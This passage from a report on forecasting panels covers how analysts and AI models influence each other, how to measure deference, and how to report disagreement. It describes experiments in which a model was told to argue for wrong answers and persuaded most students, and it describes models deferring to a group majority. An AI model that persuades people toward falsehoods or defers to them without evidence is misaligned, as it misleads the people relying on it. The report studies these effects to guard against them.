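If the range of forecasts narrows as much among people who see only the results as among those who also see other forecasts, the evidence probably explains the narrowing. If it narrows mainly among people who see other forecasts, conformity is more likely, though following a more accurate colleague can also be reasonable. To tell the two apart, the researchers would need questions that resolve soon, so they can check whether people moved towards the better forecasters or just towards the majority.

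A panel of six is too small for this design, but it can take the steps one at a time. Members give a first estimate, a second after seeing the new evidence, and a final one after seeing the other members' estimates. Before seeing the evidence, each member can also state how each possible result would change their estimate. Someone who says that a low result would leave their estimate at 1%, but drops to 0.2% after seeing the group's median, has probably responded to the group.

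An organisation with enough experts could run two panels, as the malware pilot did. New evidence should bring the two panels' estimates closer together, while conformity would narrow each panel's estimates around its own starting point. Good arguments can also move the panels' estimates further apart if each panel hears different ones. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus on whether a puzzle was realistic instead of whether it was hard. The facilitator should therefore give each panel the other's reasons, without the numbers, and collect one more estimate. If the gap remains, the panels probably disagree about how to interpret the evidence, and the client should hear both views.

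### AI in intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies, which face strategic questions every day, are adopting AI quickly. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in 2026 that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). But there seems to be no published test of whether AI makes government analysts' forecasts more accurate. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue for combining forecasting with the structured techniques that analysts already use, but they do not test the combination.

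The public record includes one alarming incident, described in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). During the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military began making plans in response. The report was false, and CNN's sources said that AI had been used to produce it. A single case can't show whether AI makes such errors more common, but it shows how far a false finding can spread once it looks like a finished judgment.

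The closest measurements come from finance, where Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied analysts after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Adopters used 40% more distinct sources and covered 34% more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. The researchers think analysts struggled to combine so much information, especially when busy. Current tools are much better but can supply even more material, which is a reason to ask analysts about one forecastable part of a question at a time.

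### What to tell the decision-maker

A strategic panel should report its combined forecast together with the spread of the estimates, the reasons for disagreement and the model's separate estimate. For the delivery company, the report could be as short as this:

| Item | Report to the board |
|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 60% chance that gasoline will average more than $3.67 over five years |
| Analysts' first-round estimates | 35%, 45%, 55%, 70% and 80% |
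| Model's sealed estimate | 65% |
| Main disagreement | The two lowest analysts expect new refineries to open by 2028 |
| For the board to decide | How much to pay for cleaner air, and how large a loss to risk |

The separate estimates let the board see whether the model and the analysts agree. They also preserve information that averaging can hide. Suppose half of a panel expects a danger to cause $100 million of damage a year and the other half expects $2 billion. The average is $1.05 billion, just above a limit of $1 billion, although nobody on the panel expects damage near the limit.

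One objection is that decision-makers want a single answer. Martin's *AI and expertise* describes intelligence as something that decision-makers delegate to reduce their uncertainty. A board that receives seven numbers may feel that the panel has left it to do the panel's work. It may also choose whichever number supports what it already wanted to do. Some decisions do need a single figure. For example, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and a regulator has to decide whether an aircraft meets that standard.

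The panel can meet this need by putting the combined forecast first and saying whether the disagreement affects the decision. Suppose the board will buy the vans if they are more likely than not to save money. If every estimate were between 55% and 70%, the board could act on the combined forecast of 60% and ignore the spread. But two analysts gave estimates below 50%, so the board should know why. It could check the plans for new refineries before ordering, or buy 100 vans first.

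None of these studies tested whether decision-makers choose better when they see the spread, so the rule is an inference from what a single figure can hide. Harford argues that part of a forecast's value comes from bringing experts and decision-makers together to think a problem through, which is a reason to involve the board earlier. Directors who have helped to set the break-even price will need less explanation of why two analysts disagree with the rest.

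## Testing whether the model dominates or defers

A panel that keeps its first-round estimates can check whether its people and its model learn from each other or just copy each other. A single forecasting question is almost never enough to tell, as a complete example shows.

### One panel from start to finish

Suppose the five analysts have to forecast whether a closed refinery will reopen by the end of June. The facilitator writes a rule for what counts as reopening and collects private estimates of 30%, 40%, 45%, 55% and 70%. Five sealed runs of the model average 20%. The facilitator then shows the analysts this average and the model's reasons, and each analyst sends a private final estimate. The last column gives the weight of advice, which is how far the analyst moved toward the model's estimate as a share of the original gap between them.

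| Analyst | First estimate | Final estimate | Distance from the model at first | Points moved | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 25% | 10 | 5 | 0.50 |
| B | 40% | 30% | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| C | 45% | 35% | 25 | 10 | 0.40 |
| D | 55% | 40% | 35 | 15 | 0.43 |
| E | 70% | 60% | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |

The average weight is 0.41. Analyst A moved the fewest points but has one of the two highest weights, while E moved twice as far and has the lowest. The median fell from 45% to 35%. Whether that was an improvement depends on what happens to the refinery:

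| Forecast | Brier score if it reopens | Brier score if it stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| People's first median, 45% | 0.303 | 0.203 |
| People's final median, 35% | 0.423 | 0.123 |
| Model, 20% | 0.640 | 0.040 |
| First median and model, equally weighted, 32.5% | 0.456 | 0.106 |

Lower scores are better, so the revision helps if the refinery stays closed and hurts if it reopens. It improves the expected score if the true chance of reopening is below 40%, halfway between the two medians, but nobody knows the true chance.

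The same table of estimates has two possible explanations. The model may have found a notice that the owner had dismissed the restart crew, and the analysts read it and sensibly lowered their forecasts. Or the model's reasons may have contained nothing new, and the analysts followed it because it is usually right. The outcome hardly helps to distinguish these explanations. The refinery would stay closed 80% of the time if the true chance of a restart was the model's 20%, and 55% of the time if it was the people's 45%, so a closed refinery is only about 1.5 times as likely under the model's forecast.

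The final estimates alone would reveal even less. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out that someone whose final answer is close to the model's may have moved a long way towards it or may have started there.

### What to track over many questions

For every question, the facilitator should keep the people's first and final medians, the model's sealed and second forecasts, and the panel's published forecast. These records allow five comparisons.

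The simplest test compares the accuracy of the people's median forecast before and after they see the model's forecast. If the final median scores better than the first over many questions, seeing the model's forecast probably helped. But an equal average of the first median and the model's sealed forecast can be calculated without anyone revising. If that average scores as well as the final median, the people's revisions added nothing beyond what averaging would have achieved.

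The facilitator can next compare how far people move when the model is right with how far they move when it is wrong. On a yes/no question, the facilitator can count the model as right if moving towards its estimate would have improved the analyst's score. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists switched to the AI's side of a treatment threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these and replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one in 38. A panel with similar figures would do better to ignore the model's advice, at least on this measure.

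Judging how well people use a model requires knowing when they follow it, as well as how often. Suppose an analyst and a model disagree on 100 yes/no questions and the model is right on 70. An analyst who follows the model on 70 questions chosen at random gets 58 right on average, while one who follows it on exactly the 70 where it is right gets all 100. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally distinguishes between the loss from following an AI too much or too little and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

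Real forecasters can't reach 100, because even a perfectly calibrated 20% forecast will look wrong one time in five. The facilitator should also compare cases where the analyst and the model started about equally far apart. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* recorded 60,252 pairs of beliefs about whether people in photographs were over 21, taken before and after participants saw an AI's recommendation. Participants changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted one they held confidently, and this was true whether the AI was right or wrong. If a panel's model is right more often when its forecasts are far from the analysts', the analysts may seem to recognise good advice when they are only reacting to the size of the disagreement.

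A third measure is the correlation between the people's errors and the model's, before and after contact with the model. A rise means that the people have taken on some of the model's mistakes. But the raw correlation is misleading on yes/no questions, because the same outcome enters both errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between human and GPT-5 errors on ForecastBench. Two forecasters who picked probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have a correlation of 0.86 on events that happen half the time. The mean squared errors in the paper's comparison, 0.51 for people and 0.45 for GPT-5, are about twice the 0.25 from always answering 50%, which suggests a problem with the data.

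The facilitator can remove most of the distortion by calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The random forecasters' correlation would then be zero. Byun and Wilder also compared forecasts of effect sizes in 43 social science experiments, which have no yes/no outcome to inflate the correlation, and found a correlation of only 0.22.

The fourth measure is how far the model moves towards the people. If the analysts' first median is 45% and the model's average forecast rises from 20% to 30% after it reads their reasons, it has moved 10 of the 25 points towards them, a weight of 0.40. Kumaran and colleagues could compare these shifts with Bayes' rule because they had told the model how accurate its adviser was. A panel rarely knows how accurate its analysts are, so it has to check whether the model's second forecasts score better than its sealed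 ones. If they don't, and the model keeps moving towards the analysts, it is probably deferring.

Finally, the published forecast should beat the best single source, whether that is the people's first median, the model's sealed forecast or a market price. The facilitator has to choose that source based on its record on earlier questions. Whichever source does best on the questions being scored will have had some luck, so comparing the panel with it will make the panel look worse than it is.

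### Experiments with wrong AI advice

These records show what happened but not why, because people receive the model's forecast and the evidence behind it together. Experimenters can separate the two by knowingly giving people wrong advice.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this with a language model in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about.

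| Model's record in the first four conversations | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

The students had noticed the model's record, but most of them still gave way to it after it had been wrong all four times. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The model was no more successful when it argued for a true answer, winning 76% of those final conversations compared with 82% when it argued for a false one, a difference that was not significant.

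People needed feedback to tell the helpful model from the unhelpful one. In the summary figures for all the experiments, people who learned the answers followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. This is a problem for forecasting panels, whose members may wait months to learn whether the model was right, and a good reason to give them practice questions with quick answers.

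These were students, and the researchers had told the model to persuade them, but professionals who see a plain recommendation can do badly too. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI's suggested ratings, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the AI was wrong.

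According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found that one obvious remedy, visual explanations, did not remove the harm that biased AI advice did to clinicians' accuracy. Paying people to be right helped somewhat in an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Participants answered questions about visual details in films, with optional access to AI advice that was nearly always wrong. They got 28% right without the AI and 10% with it, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. A bonus for right answers and a penalty for wrong ones raised accuracy with the AI to 17%, partly because people asked for its advice less often.

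### Shifting the model's estimate on practice questions

Wrong advice shows how badly a panel can go astray, but a small random error is a better instrument for measuring influence. The facilitator can run the test like this:

1. Choose practice questions whose answers nobody on the panel knows, and collect private first estimates.
2. For each analyst and each question, toss a coin and display the model's estimate either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, without its reasons.
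3. Collect final estimates and calculate how far they followed the shift.

share followed = (average final estimate after upward shifts − average after downward shifts) ÷ 20

On the refinery question, some analysts would see 30% and others 10%. If each kept the same weight of advice, five analysts who all saw 30% would average 42% and five who all saw 10% would average 34%. The averages would differ by about 8 points when the figures shown differ by 20, so the analysts would follow about 0.41 of the shift.

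This is stronger evidence than an ordinary weight of advice because the coin flip is unrelated to anything about the refineries. An analyst who goes from 40% to 30% may have remembered a relevant fact or just reconsidered. Such changes are equally likely after upward and downward shifts, so they cancel out over many questions, leaving only the influence of the displayed number. Unlike the ordinary weight, this calculation also works when an analyst starts close to the model.

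The closest precedent with people is *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021), an experiment in which 216 students estimated large quantities before and after seeing estimates from others in their group. People tend to underestimate such quantities. The typical guess is about 250,000 when the true number is a million. To counter this, one condition showed students the estimates closest to a figure deliberately set above the group's median. The students didn't know how these estimates were chosen, and the group's accuracy improved more than when they saw random or central ones.

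Many of those students didn't move at all, while the rest moved by widely varying amounts. An average of 0.41 can likewise mean that everyone moves two-fifths of the way to the model, or that two analysts copy it and three ignore it. The facilitator should therefore also look at the individual results, because the two cases need different remedies.

A share of 0.41 isn't by itself evidence that the model dominates, because analysts as accurate as the model should move about halfway towards its estimate. The facilitator can learn more by varying the size of the shift, because an analyst who checks the model's figure against other evidence should follow a smaller share of a 25-point error than of a 5-point one. To leave room for large shifts, the facilitator needs questions on which the model's real estimate is between about 30% and 70%.

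Answers in the model's training data can make its estimates unrealistically good. The facilitator can avoid this by using forecasts that the model made and the panel stored before the events were settled.

The facilitator can run the same test on the model by giving it the same reasons several times, with a false panel median of 45% in some runs and 65% in others, and measuring how far its forecast moves with the median. *Source-Dependent Deference* similarly gave falsified findings to an AI agent that reads medical images, and the supposed source of a finding affected the result. A panel could therefore also vary whether the median is attributed to experts, the public or another model.

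### Consent, debriefing and live decisions

Unlike a model, people need to be debriefed after the test. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the consent form disclosed that the study involved some deception. Afterwards, the researchers explained that the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for particular answers, and gave each participant the correct answers to all the questions. A panel's facilitator should do the same and also show each analyst the model's real estimates. Otherwise, an analyst might go on believing a false number or conclude that the model is worse than it is.

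The facilitator should never alter an estimate used for a live decision. A board might order vans because of a made-up number, and the people who bear the cost would not have agreed to take part in the test. Analysts who later found out would have reason to distrust everything the facilitator showed them. The facilitator should tell them from the start that altered numbers appear only in practice sessions.

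On live questions, the facilitator can run a randomised test without deceiving the analysts. For example, a random half could see the model's true estimate a day before the others, and everyone could submit an estimate in between. The difference between the two halves' estimates measures the effect of seeing the forecast, but it can't separate the effect of the number from that of the model's reasons unless the facilitator also reveals those at different times. Everyone has the same information by the final round.

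### How many questions it takes

Measuring influence takes far fewer questions than measuring accuracy. Suppose the final estimates in the shift test vary by 12 points for reasons unrelated to the shift. If five analysts each answer 20 practice questions, their 100 final estimates would give the share followed a standard error of about 0.12. That is precise enough to distinguish a panel that ignores the model from one that copies it.

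To learn whether contact makes forecasts more accurate, the panel compares scores on the same questions before and after. The number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

n = (2.8 × standard deviation of the change in score ÷ average gain)²

The best available figure for the standard deviation is 0.117, which is how much the change in log loss varied across questions in Schneider and Schramm's groups of three different models with the same information. At that level of variation, detecting a gain of 0.02, about what those groups achieved, takes about 270 questions, and detecting a gain of 0.01 takes about 1,070. The study used 202 questions, so it had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a gain as large as the one it reported. The Brier score would hardly have helped, since the equivalent calculation gives about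 250 questions.

A hybrid panel may well need more questions. In the same study's other three conditions, the standard deviation was between 0.194 and 0.308, so detecting a gain of 0.02 would take between 740 and 1,860 questions. The refinery panel's ten-point revision improves log loss by 0.17 if the refinery stays closed and worsens it by 0.25 if it reopens. If every question produced a revision like that, and 40% of the events happened, the standard deviation would be about 0.20, within the same range, and the panel would need about 820 questions.

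At two questions a week, 270 questions take more than two and a half years and 1,070 take about ten years. The developer will have replaced the model several times by then. A single panel can therefore expect to detect only large gains or losses in accuracy. To detect smaller ones, organisations will have to pool results from many panels that follow the same procedure.

### From symptom to remedy

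In the meantime, a panel can act on patterns in its records that suggest a particular fault. Most of the causes in this table are inferences, so the facilitator should change one step at a time and see whether the pattern goes away.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to change |
|---|---|---|
| First estimates are already close to the model's | Analysts consulted the same model, or read the same AI summaries | Private investigation: ask for a list of AI tools, and group those estimates with the model's |
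| Analysts follow the model equally whether it is right or wrong | They don't know its record | Feedback: add practice questions with quick answers, and show the model's scores by type of question |
| Analysts follow large shifts as readily as small ones | They copy the number without checking it | Reveal: show the reasons first and the number later, and allow more time |
| Analysts barely move, although the model is much more accurate | They are attached to their first estimates | Combination: apply a fixed weight to first estimates and the sealed forecast |
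| Error correlation jumps after contact | Final estimates repeat the model's mistakes | Combination: use the people's first estimates instead of their final ones |
| The model moves towards the people and gets no more accurate | It defers to a majority or to a confident comment | Second run: remove estimates and names, and require evidence for each change |
| People's estimates converge after discussion, but their median doesn't improve | Members follow the majority, or the model argues unopposed | Discussion: have the model argue both sides, at the same length as people's entries |
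| The published forecast is worse than the best single source | A weak source has too much weight, or the model counts twice | Role and weights: reduce the weak source's share or drop it |
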